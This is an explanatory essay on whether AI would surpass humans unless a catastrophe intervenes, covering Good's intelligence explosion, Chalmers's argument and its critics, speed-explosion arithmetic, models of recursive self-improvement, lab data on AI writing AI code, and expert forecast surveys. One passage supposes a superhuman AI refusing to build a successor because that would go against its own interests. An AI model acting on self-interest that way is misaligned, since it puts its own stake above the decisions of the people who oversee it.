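# Would AI still surpass humans after a global catastrophe, and can anyone say what would follow?

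## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what people use their intelligence for, such as proving theorems, writing software or diagnosing an illness. Since the 1960s, some people who build or think about such machines have predicted that they will one day do nearly all of this work better than any human. The prediction is often that AI will surpass human intelligence unless a disaster, such as a nuclear war or a pandemic, stops its development.

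The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris (2016) gave a popular version of the claim in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, which has drawn more than six million views. Harris asked his audience to picture two doors. Behind one, computer hardware and software stop improving. His serious examples of what could cause this were a full-scale nuclear war, a global pandemic and an asteroid impact. Behind the other, people keep improving their machines every year until the machines are smarter than humans. Harris argued that the speed of progress doesn't matter, because any continued progress would eventually produce such machines.

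Even if all that is right, a disaster might cancel the outcome or only delay it until the survivors have rebuilt their universities and chip factories. Harris had cancellation in mind, since the event behind his first door has to prevent improvement "permanently, generation after generation". It is far from obvious that a nuclear war or a pandemic would meet such a demanding condition.

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has described a much milder event: an invasion of Taiwan in which missiles destroy the factories that make advanced chips. In *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, an early 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he named it as one of the things that could upset his forecast that very capable AI will arrive soon. He counted it as a delay of ten years. Such a war would be an interruption, meaning any event that halts or seriously slows AI development,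 whatever its cause or length. It need not be a global catastrophe, which the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a large forecasting exercise, defined as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

The claim also ends at the point when AI surpasses humans. Whether people would then be rich, idle, subordinate or dead is a separate question, and on one long-standing view nobody can predict the answer. So a person can believe that AI will surpass humans if nothing interrupts the work, doubt that it would do so after a collapse of industrial society, and have no opinion about what would follow. Evidence for one of these positions may not support the others.

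### Where the claim comes from

The prediction that AI will surpass humans is older than the exception for a global catastrophe. The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the idea that human survival depends on building an "ultraintelligent machine" early. He defined this as "a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however ...", and the philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, traces the basic argument to that passage. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than any human could, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be what Good called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it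 is docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, a condition of Good's that people tend to forget.

Good thought it more probable than not that such a machine would be built in the twentieth century. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, quoted that forecast in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), which he presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Because enthusiasts had already been making such claims for thirty years, he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this range largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and 2030 has not yet passed. Besides AI, his forecast allowed for computer networks that "wake up", very close links between people and computers,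 and biological improvement of the human brain.

When he asked what might prevent this, he looked mostly for obstacles inside the science. Machine minds might be impossible, as the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle had argued in different ways. Or single neurons might do far more computing than most researchers supposed. In that case, the hardware of the day fell short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion, and progress might level off before closing the gap. He dismissed legal bans, arguing that automation brings such large military and economic advantages that a ban only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He did not include war or disease in that discussion.

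Chalmers attached the words "absent defeaters" to each step of a formal argument for superintelligence. He defined a defeater as anything that keeps intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems. Disasters count, and his example is a nuclear war that "might set back our technological capacity enormously". A lack of interest and a deliberate decision to prevent the research also count, though Harris includes neither behind his first door. Had Chalmers defined a defeater as anything that prevents the outcome, he would have concluded only that superintelligence will arrive unless something prevents it, which is trivially true. Loose versions of the claim would be trivial in the same way if "disaster" covered every way progress might stop, including a failure of the research.

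### Human-level, superhuman, superintelligent

The claim turns on the word "surpass", and writers set the bar at very different heights.

Human-level AI is the lowest level, which Chalmers defines as a system at least as intelligent as an average human. Surveys of AI researchers usually ask instead about "high-level machine intelligence", defined by the work machines can do, though the wording varies between surveys.

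Superhuman AI is more capable than the most capable human across nearly all intellectual work. The most capable person is far more capable than the average one, so a forecast for human-level AI is not a forecast for superhuman AI. Machines already beat every human at chess and Go, but a program that can only play chess is not superhuman AI in this sense. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, expects AI to overtake humans in stages. Nick Lichtenberg (2026), in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings*, reports that Hinton predicts AI will surpass the best mathematicians within a decade, but that closing the gap with Einstein might take more like twenty years.

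The philosopher Nick Bostrom defines superintelligence as AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Chalmers specifies that a superintelligence must be at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Good's ultraintelligent machine, which must "far surpass" the cleverest person at everything, is closer to superintelligence than to AI that is merely superhuman.

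Journalists often treat the last two terms as the same. CNA's September 2026 commentary *How would AI kill all humans?* describes superintelligent AI as AI "that's more capable than humans". By that definition, a machine only slightly more capable than people is already superintelligent. But Good's argument about machines designing machines is meant to support the step from slightly better to vastly better, so a definition should not assume it.

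Chalmers initially assumes that intelligence is a single quantity, and admits that someone might deny this. A definition based on range of work requires a weaker assumption, because it allows comparison task by task. But it leaves somewhat vague which tasks count and how many exceptions "nearly all" permits.

None of the definitions requires a machine to be conscious. Hinton told the same audience that AI companies are creating a new kind of being, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered that they are creating interactive fiction, trained to predict the language of actual beings. Lichtenberg presents this as a dispute about inner experience. Chalmers sets such disputes aside by measuring intelligence purely by behaviour. He argues that systems with superintelligent output would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. Marcus could therefore be right that these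 systems are not beings without this affecting the claim that AI would surpass humans.

### Three meanings of "singularity"

Much of the writing on this subject uses the term "the singularity", which Vinge brought into use for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence. The term has since acquired several meanings. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, distinguished three of them in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and described a modest and a strong version of each.

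*Accelerating change* is the idea that technological advances speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. The strong version holds that technological change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky names the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an advocate.

The *event horizon*, in Vinge's original sense, is a limit to prediction. The modest version says that minds better than ours will make the future far stranger than gadgets could. The strong version says that you would have to be at least as intelligent as such a mind to know what it would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Anyone who could tell where it would move could play chess at its level.

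The third meaning is Good's *intelligence explosion*, a rapid rise in machine intelligence caused by each generation of machines designing a better one. Yudkowsky describes the strong version as a chain reaction, in which each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The process then grows until something physical stops it. If each improvement triggered only 0.9 of another, the process would die out after ten improvements in all, counting the first (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on). Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes explosions by what has to improve: software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production. This matters after a disaster because a war that destroys chip factories removes something the last type depends on, while a purely software explosion could in principle run on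 the chips that survive.

The bare claim that AI will surpass humans doesn't depend on accelerating change, an intelligence explosion or a limit to prediction. It requires only that people keep improving their machines, as Harris noted when he said that exponential progress was unnecessary. Predicting when it will happen, however, requires something like accelerating change, since the date usually comes from extending a trend, as Vinge's did. An interruption damages this prediction most directly, because a disaster that breaks the trend invalidates the date even if the machines eventually arrive. The claim that superintelligence will follow soon after superhuman AI depends on an intelligence explosion, and the claim that the world afterwards is unknowable depends on a limit to prediction.

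Nobody can consistently hold the strong versions of all of these. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay gives the example of a forecaster who extends today's hardware trend past the arrival of superhuman AI to predict what 2099 will be like. This contradicts the limit to prediction, because the forecast describes a world shaped by minds smarter than the forecaster's. It also contradicts the explosion, because progress would outpace the old trend. Vinge avoids these contradictions by following the trend only until superhuman intelligence arrives and discarding his models after that. The limit to prediction and the explosion also conflict somewhat, because saying that superhuman machines will set about building better machines already predicts what they will do.

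### Forecasts with a condition

"AI will surpass humans unless a catastrophe stops the work" is a conditional forecast, meaning one that holds only under a stated assumption. Suppose a commuter says that if her train runs tomorrow, there is a 95% chance that she will be at her desk by nine. The drivers may strike, so she gives the train a 60% chance of running, and without it she will certainly be late. Her chance of being at her desk by nine is then 0.95 × 0.6, or 57%. A colleague who reports that she is "95% sure to be in by nine" has left out the condition and so overstated her confidence. Her forecast also doesn't cover what she will do if the train is cancelled. She may take the bus and arrive at eleven, or she may stay at home.

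People drop the conditions from forecasts about AI in the same way. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it could be only a few years before AI is "better than humans at essentially everything". The sentence, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes at length, begins "If the exponential continues", and Amodei says outright that this is not certain. Without that condition, a statement about where a trend leads becomes an unconditional prediction. His condition is also different from the absence of disaster. The trend could flatten in a world at peace because the methods stopped working or the money ran out, so paraphrasing his condition as "unless there is a war" would overstate his confidence.

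A headline has even less room to state assumptions. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Poses 50% Risk to Humanity by 2030, Researcher Warns* (2026) gives a number and a year but no assumption, so someone who reads only the headline cannot tell whether the 50% holds outright or only if somebody first builds superhuman AI. Careful writers also leave out conditions. Chalmers quotes Good on the last invention but stops just before the proviso that the machine be docile.

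Other statements come without any condition. Lichtenberg quotes Hinton as saying, "I think it's going to get much more intelligent than us," and adding that this was his guess. Hinton may have considered the chance of a nuclear war and thought it too small to mention, or he may have taken the survival of the laboratories for granted, as people do in conversation.

Amodei's interview with Patel is more useful because he breaks down his number there. He gave a 90% chance that what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" will arrive within ten years. He attributed five of the remaining ten points to the unpredictability of the world, including the invasion of Taiwan and turmoil inside the AI companies. The other five reflect his doubt about whether AI will master work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or planning a mission to Mars. His 90% is therefore an unconditional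 forecast, which already allows for interruptions. The forecast conditional on no such interruption is 0.90 divided by 0.95, or just under 95%. The two figures are close only because Amodei thinks a long interruption is unlikely.

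## The argument that AI would surpass humans if nothing stops it

People who doubt that AI will surpass humans often don't say which part of the claim they doubt. Chalmers wrote his 2010 argument partly to make them choose. He labels human-level AI simply "AI", superhuman AI "AI+" and superintelligence "AI++". The argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI, before long (the equivalence premise).
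2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after (the extension premise).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after (the amplification premise).

It follows that there will be superintelligence, provided no defeater intervenes at any step. Chalmers cautiously uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years, but he thought it more likely than not to arrive before 2100.

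The claim that AI will surpass humans depends only on the first two premises. The third is about how far AI would surpass humans, and it is the easiest of the three to doubt.

### Equivalence: can machines match people?

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with brain emulation, which means simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce a person's behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, because it consists of parts that obey physical laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate such a machine, if necessary by simulating its physics. A good enough simulation would behave roughly as a human does, and since he measures intelligence by behaviour, it would count as AI.

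Several famous objections to AI don't refute this argument. Penrose holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no ordinary computer can carry out. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus held that the brain doesn't work by applying rules to symbols. But both allow that the brain may be a mechanism of some kind, and the premise doesn't require AI to be an ordinary computer or to follow symbolic rules. Engineers could build a device that used whatever processes the brain uses.

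An objector has to go further and claim that something non-mechanical helps produce human behaviour and that nobody could ever reproduce it. This is a strong form of dualism, the view that the mind is not purely physical. Chalmers is sympathetic to some dualist views of consciousness but finds little evidence for this one. He doesn't call the matter settled, because scientists still know so little about the brain.

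Emulation might also take too long. In a 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers considered the suggestion that the brain is too complex to emulate within centuries. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual cells and their connections, another century for the remaining structure inside neurons and the overall architecture, and a third century for the body and its surroundings. He admitted these were guesses.

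Chalmers's second argument for the premise is that evolution has already produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People can plan, so they should be able to do it much faster. A selection effect weakens this argument. Intelligence might be so hard to evolve that it appears on hardly any planets, but anyone who wonders about this would still be living on one of those few. Our own existence is therefore weak evidence that the process is easy to repeat. Carl Shulman, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, raised this objection with Bostrom, and Chalmers partly accepted it. He agreed with them that octopuses, which evolved their intelligence separately from us, are evidence for the argument despite the selection effect. But he relied mainly on emulation, rather than evolution, to support the premise.

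AI companies today instead use machine learning, in which a program improves at a task by adjusting itself to large amounts of data. Chalmers listed this among the possible routes, but in 2010 he thought nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. He also conceded that the history of AI is a long series of confident predictions followed by disappointment. Those failures count against particular methods and dates, but much less against the premise, because emulation would remain possible even if every shortcut failed.

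### Extension: from matching to surpassing

Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If people reach human-level AI by such a method, AI should surpass the human level soon afterwards. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because parents who became better at it would not have cleverer children.

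Emulation has the same weakness, since a more accurate copy of an average brain is still an average brain. So although emulation best supports the first premise, it gives little direct support to the second. Chalmers answers that emulated researchers, running on fast hardware or in large numbers, would speed up the search for an extendible method. People could also experiment on emulated brains and learn how thinking works.

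Machine learning doesn't have this gap, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer, and they have been doing both for years. The economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) collect estimates of the pace in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Developers have increased the computing power used for training by a factor of four to five every year since 2010. Better algorithms have also cut the computing power needed for a given level of performance by about two thirds each year.

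Chalmers can't disprove that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, or that our ability to build minds stops at exactly our own level, but he thinks it would be surprising if evolution had only recently reached the limit. Progress might instead stop at a local peak, where every small change makes a system worse even though far better systems exist. He considers this less likely because a design can vary in so many directions, and designers can jump to a distant but promising idea without going through every step in between.

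### Two arguments that name no technique

Any particular method of building AI that surpasses humans may fail, but a more general argument does not depend on which method works. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. A government can withhold funding from a line of research, but instruments and general understanding keep improving until even a tiny effort is enough to succeed.

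Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult for people ever to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even though research in general continues. Either could be true of superhuman AI. The existence of human brains counts against the first possibility, at least for human-level AI. The second would require a ban or a lack of interest that lasted as long as science did.

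The conjecture has no date. Bostrom points out that a distant outcome can be easier to predict than a near one. You may not know where a traveller will be an hour into her journey, but still know that she will have arrived after five. Similarly, someone can be confident that AI will surpass humans without saying when. The conjecture also includes an exception for a global catastrophe, which could effectively stop research.

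Vinge's argument that a ban only gives the advantage to a rival counts against Bostrom's second possibility, that people could build the technology but never do. Vinge concluded that progress would continue even if every government understood the danger and was terrified of it. A government may want nobody to have superhuman AI but still prefer building it to letting an enemy have it alone. He applied the same reasoning to safety rules, because he thought that rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman machine would also make it less capable, so competitors would favour the unrestrained version.

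Chalmers once raised the subject with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy. They agreed that the American government would probably not try to prevent superhuman AI, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to develop it first.

Vinge's argument shows that abstention is unstable when rivals cannot check on each other, but not that they never could. It also weakens if only a few countries have the chips and expertise to compete, since fewer parties would have to agree. Chalmers also takes the competitive pressure seriously, but he thinks that if anything prevents superintelligence, it will most likely be a decision not to build it, or a lack of desire to. A superhuman machine might make that decision itself if it concluded that creating a more capable successor was against its interests.

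### Amplification: from superhuman AI to superintelligence

The third premise is a more detailed version of Good's argument about machines that design machines. Suppose that people build a system somewhat more intelligent than themselves, and call the difference one step. Because the system is one step better than its makers, it can design something at least one step better than anything they could design. Its successor can do the same, and so on. Chalmers needs this pattern to hold only for as many steps as it takes to reach superintelligence, which might be a hundred.

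The premise therefore assumes that better designers make proportionally better machines, which he calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis might fail because intelligence has a ceiling, because being more intelligent does not make a system a better designer, or because returns diminish. Suppose that the first machine is 10% more intelligent than its makers, the second is 5% more intelligent than the first, and each later gain is half the one before. Even in an endless sequence, no machine would be more than about 21% more intelligent than the original makers.

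The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller gains converges. Chalmers replied that his argument defines every step as at least as large as the first. The logic therefore holds, and a critic has to deny that the next full-sized step is available. Chalmers's reply is correct, but it does not settle whether such steps are available.

Chalmers offers very little evidence on that question. He thinks a 10% gain would probably lead to breakthroughs that made the next gain even larger. His one example is Alan Turing, whose work led to the computer and whose design abilities he describes as only slightly greater than an ordinary person's. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad objects that a case from the start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, is no evidence about later generations of machines. The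 example also conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer, which suggests that greater intelligence does not always bring greater design ability.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences offered a good parody of the argument. If we trained a "superteacher" who surpassed every existing teacher, the superteacher could train even better teachers, since training teachers is part of teaching, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Few people would expect that to happen. Chalmers suggests that the limits of the human brain might stop the teachers but wouldn't stop machines. He may be right, but then Good's chain of reasoning cannot establish an explosion without this difference between brains and machines. Chalmers wrote in 2012 that his argument might depend largely on the proportionality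 thesis, and that he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries had concentrated on it.

The logician Selmer Bringsjord tried to rule out superintelligence in principle. He argued that ordinary computers can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class. Chalmers answered that superintelligence wouldn't require such a machine. Mice, apes and Einstein may all belong to the same class as ordinary computers, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think any human is near the top of it.

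Two critics, Robin Hanson and Prinz, accepted more of the argument. Hanson, an economist, thought its conclusion too weak to be interesting, because rising IQ scores and cultural development would lead to superintelligence anyway. Chalmers replied that average scores have been rising by three points a decade, or 90 points in three centuries, which might make people superhuman by today's standards but still far short of superintelligent.

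The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2012), in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom*, objected that the argument proves "both too much and too little". If superintelligence is so likely, he reasoned, it has probably arisen already, and we are probably living in one of its simulations. The simulation's makers would then destroy us before we became a threat to them. Chalmers answered that they would probably run most simulations unobserved and collect the statistics at the end, so we would pose little danger to them. Prinz also thought that we might destroy ourselves by more ordinary means, such as disease, weapons or environmental damage. Chalmers did not dispute this, since he claims only that superintelligence will arrive if no such disaster happens.

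### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad's main argument doesn't depend on any flaw in Chalmers's example. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where people catch the easy fish first and each later one takes longer. In the 1950s American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, and by the 2000s fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and the industry kept chips improving by spending far more. Thorstad doubts that artificial researchers would escape this, because the problems themselves get harder, whoever works on them.

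He adds that progress runs into bottlenecks and physical limits, such as the heat chips give off and the size of atoms. He also thinks that more computing power adds surprisingly little intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance.

That last point is weaker than it looks because it depends on the scale used. Chess ratings are roughly logarithmic, and each extra 400 points multiplies a player's odds of winning by about ten. A steady rise in ratings therefore means exponential growth in odds. The problem affects both sides, and Chalmers admits that if his argument works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that measure.

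Thorstad argues against the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude greater than human intelligence. He grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and he allows that the increasing difficulty of discoveries may not be a severe obstacle to going a little beyond present knowledge. His critique therefore seriously weakens the third premise but has very little effect on the second. Someone could accept all of it and still expect human researchers to build superhuman AI through patient work.

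### The speed-explosion sum

Even if machines stopped becoming more intelligent, they could still become faster. Chalmers imagines a being that achieves in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of scientists achieved in five years. It would matter little whether this being was technically more intelligent than the scientists.

The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the argument for a "speed explosion" in 1985, and Yudkowsky put it into a few lines in 1996. Suppose that computer designers need two years of work to double the speed of processors, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those processors. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now think twice as fast, so their next two years of work take one calendar year, the next two take six months, and so on:

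2 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 4 years

Each term is half the previous one, so every doubling halves the time left. Ten doublings make the designers about a thousand times faster and leave only a day and a half of the four years. In theory, speed becomes infinite when the four years are over, but the laws of physics would stop the process before then, perhaps at speeds far beyond a human's.

The sum assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work. If Thorstad is right, each should take more work than the last. The effect is easy to calculate, because the time a doubling takes is the work it requires divided by the designers' speed.

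| Work for each doubling, compared with the previous one | Calendar years for successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 … | Speed becomes infinite after 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 … | Speed becomes infinite after 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 … | Steady exponential growth |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 … | Growth keeps slowing |

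Diminishing returns therefore don't prevent an explosion unless the work needed for each doubling grows at least as fast as the designers' ability to do it. In the second row, each doubling is harder than the last, but the explosion still happens, though it takes twice as long. Thorstad's examples show that ideas get harder to find, but they come from industries whose products didn't do the research.

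Some of the work also does not speed up. Suppose that each doubling in the first row requires an extra six months in a chip factory, however fast the designers think. Ten doublings then take about nine years instead of four, and no doubling can take less than six months. That is still extremely fast by ordinary standards, but there is no longer a date at which speed becomes infinite.

### When does feedback sustain itself?

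Cunningham and colleagues turn this reasoning into a model of AI research. The model centers on algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when developers need less computing power to train a system to a given level. To illustrate, they calculate that algorithmic progress between 2019 and 2026 cut the training time for a system as good as GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

The model relies on elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which an output changes when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If algorithmic efficiency rises by 1% while the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stay fixed, the result depends on how much the pace of new improvements rises. If it rises by more than 1%, progress accelerates without outside help, which the economists call "self-sustaining acceleration". If it rises by exactly 1%, growth is exponential. If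 it rises by less, progress fades. These outcomes match the table because the total elasticity is exactly 1 when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last.

Two loops contribute to the total. In one, existing discoveries make new ones easier or harder to find. Economists have estimated the elasticity of this effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and it is well below 1. In the other, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the elasticities of its two links.

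Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first loop contributes 0.4, a 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 0.5% more capable, and a 1% gain in capability speeds up new improvements by 1.6%. The second loop then contributes 0.5 × 1.6, or 0.8, and the total of 1.2 is enough for acceleration. Now suppose the AI systems generate more ideas than the company has computers to test, so the 1.6 falls to 0.8. The second loop then contributes only 0.4, the total drops to 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. A shortage of training data, or of human researchers with good judgement about what to try, could have a similar effect.

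In this model, progress could slow down even after machines took over AI research completely, because the remaining discoveries were too hard or too few chips were available for experiments. An intelligence explosion therefore might not happen, although Good wrote that one would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

AI progress could also accelerate, but only briefly. Suppose that training a system involves two processes that cost the same, and that AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI made that process free, the total cost would fall only by half. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, since AI is likely to help most where researchers can easily check the results. Revenue from more capable systems might extend a spurt by paying for more chips, but the economists expect that loop to be slower.

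### AI doing AI research in 2025 and 2026

Good and Chalmers had to imagine machines that contributed to AI research, but Anthropic now has figures on how much its own AI contributes. According to the company's *When AI builds itself*, its staff wrote their code themselves until 2023, then began copying short snippets from chatbots, and from 2025 used coding agents, programs that write and edit entire files on their own. Claude, the company's AI system, now writes 80% of Anthropic's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article on the company's figures. The share was under 5% before the preview release of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code.

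OpenAI has published a chart of how much its median researcher spends on AI per day, which the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog. The figure was close to zero in February 2026, around $150 in June and about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the jump in late July came when employees gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra.

Those figures show how much the companies use AI but are much weaker evidence of what they gain from it. A researcher who spends $600 a day on agents may or may not be discovering more. Measuring the amount of code has the same drawback. Engineers at Anthropic merged roughly eight times as many lines per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but nobody thinks they made eight times as many advances. The companies also sell the tools they are describing, so they have an incentive to present them favorably.

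Estimates of productivity are closer to what the model requires. In a survey by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly 4. Both estimates rely on people's own impressions. Cunningham and colleagues think the upward trend is clear but the size of the estimates is hard to interpret, and they would like companies to run randomised trials.

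Tests of the models give mixed results. Recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on AI research problems that involve optimising something, but they rarely solve complex debugging problems. A company that wanted to hand over its research entirely would need models with both skills, and with good judgement about which experiments are worth running.

Cunningham and colleagues used what data they had to estimate whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure AI capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. They calculate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that each point has made it 9% more productive since coding agents appeared.

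By their estimates, tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index, and each point raises the effective amount of research by 9%. AI that much better would therefore not quite double effective research. But on their reading of the recent record, companies have needed to triple research effort to triple efficiency again. AI supplies part of that increase, and companies have to supply the rest by hiring people and buying chips.

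The conclusion depends heavily on how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The 15% threshold assumes that it triples every year, but the estimates that the economists list for leading systems range from 2.5 times a year for the first stage of training to 10 times for the whole process. If nothing else in the formula changes, the threshold is about 18% with the low estimate and 7% with the high one. A gain of 9% a point would exceed the lower threshold.

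The threshold could also be too low. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, and Cunningham and colleagues leave this kind of growth out of their calculation. If research effort has grown faster than they assumed, each unit of effort has achieved less and the threshold should be higher.

In a July 2026 note on the paper for METR (2026), two of the economists called the calibration "very loose" and said they couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The September version adds that the gain per point has been rising. The best current estimate is therefore that AI speeds up AI research but does not yet sustain its own acceleration, though a modest error could overturn this estimate.

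### Superhuman at which work?

Some researchers regard AI as a normal technology, like electricity or the internet, whose effects arrive only as fast as organisations learn to use it. Business figures so far are consistent with this view. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten said that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. This is good evidence that adoption is slow, but it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do, because a hospital taking ten years to change its procedures would not prevent a laboratory from building superhuman AI in five.

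Uneven ability is more of a problem for the claim that AI will surpass humans. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter to the rest of the economy. The loop needs only the narrow kind. AI could become far better than any person at making programs efficient, where a computer can check the answer at once, but remain mediocre at running a company, where it may take years to find out whether a decision was right. It would then not be superhuman across nearly all intellectual work, even if it improved very fast at some of it.

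Chalmers anticipated this when he restated his argument without assuming that intelligence is a single quantity. He needs only one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a link between it and the other abilities people care about. The link can be indirect, because a superb designer that is bad at management might still design a separate system that is good at it. But if data is missing, a better designer may not help either, since it would still have to wait to learn how the company's decisions turned out.

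## What experts were asked about timing, and how forecasts have held up

The argument that AI would surpass humans doesn't include a date, and even Chalmers's "before long" can mean centuries. Specific years usually come from surveys of AI researchers, and the organisers of the best-known surveys worded their questions to exclude disaster. A date from one of these surveys is therefore a forecast that assumes no disaster, even when a newspaper leaves out that condition.

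### The exception in the questions

In 2011 Bostrom and his colleague Anders Sandberg gave a questionnaire to people at a conference on machine intelligence, and 35 filled it in. The main question asked by what year, "assuming no global catastrophe halts progress", they would assign a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence. The median answer for a 50% chance was 2050.

Müller and Bostrom changed the wording for a larger survey in 2012 and 2013, telling respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, adopted the same phrase (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024).

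Under either wording, a researcher who expects a nuclear war next year and one who thinks such a war impossible should give the same date, because both have to imagine a world without it. So we can't infer from the dates how likely the respondents think a disaster is, or whether and when they would expect AI to arrive after one.

The two wordings exclude slightly different events. A pandemic that killed a billion people without closing laboratories would be a global catastrophe, but it would not halt progress, so Sandberg and Bostrom's respondents had no reason to exclude it. The later phrase covers more, since a long economic depression or a war over Taiwan might seriously disrupt science even if few people died. It is unclear whether a government ban on AI research would count, since the rest of science would carry on. Respondents had to decide that for themselves, which is unfortunate,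 because Chalmers thought a decision not to build superintelligence was the most likely thing to prevent it.

Summaries tend to omit the condition that science continues without disruption. Müller and Bostrom left it out of their own abstract, which gives a one in two chance of high-level machine intelligence "around 2040-2050". A review of the field, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), also repeats the best-known AI Impacts date without it. Grace and colleagues included it, beginning the relevant sentence of their abstract with "If science continues undisrupted".

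### Müller and Bostrom's survey

To avoid an argument about what intelligence is, Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine's ability to do the work of most professions "at least as well as a typical human". One expert still replied that he or she could not say what a typical human was.

They invited about 550 people from four groups, and 170 replied. The table gives the median year by which each group put the chance of HLMI at 10%, 50% and 90%. The last column gives the median estimate of the chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI.

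| Group | Replies | 10% | 50% | 90% | Superintelligence within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 60% |
| Participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 55% |
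| The 100 most cited AI researchers | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 50% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 75% |

The overall 50% year of 2040 depends heavily on the second row, which covers people who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work. They supplied 72 of the 170 replies, and they tend to believe that the field should be building AGI. The median in every other group was 2048 or 2050. The figure for the most cited researchers, perhaps the one most people want to know, comes from 29 people.

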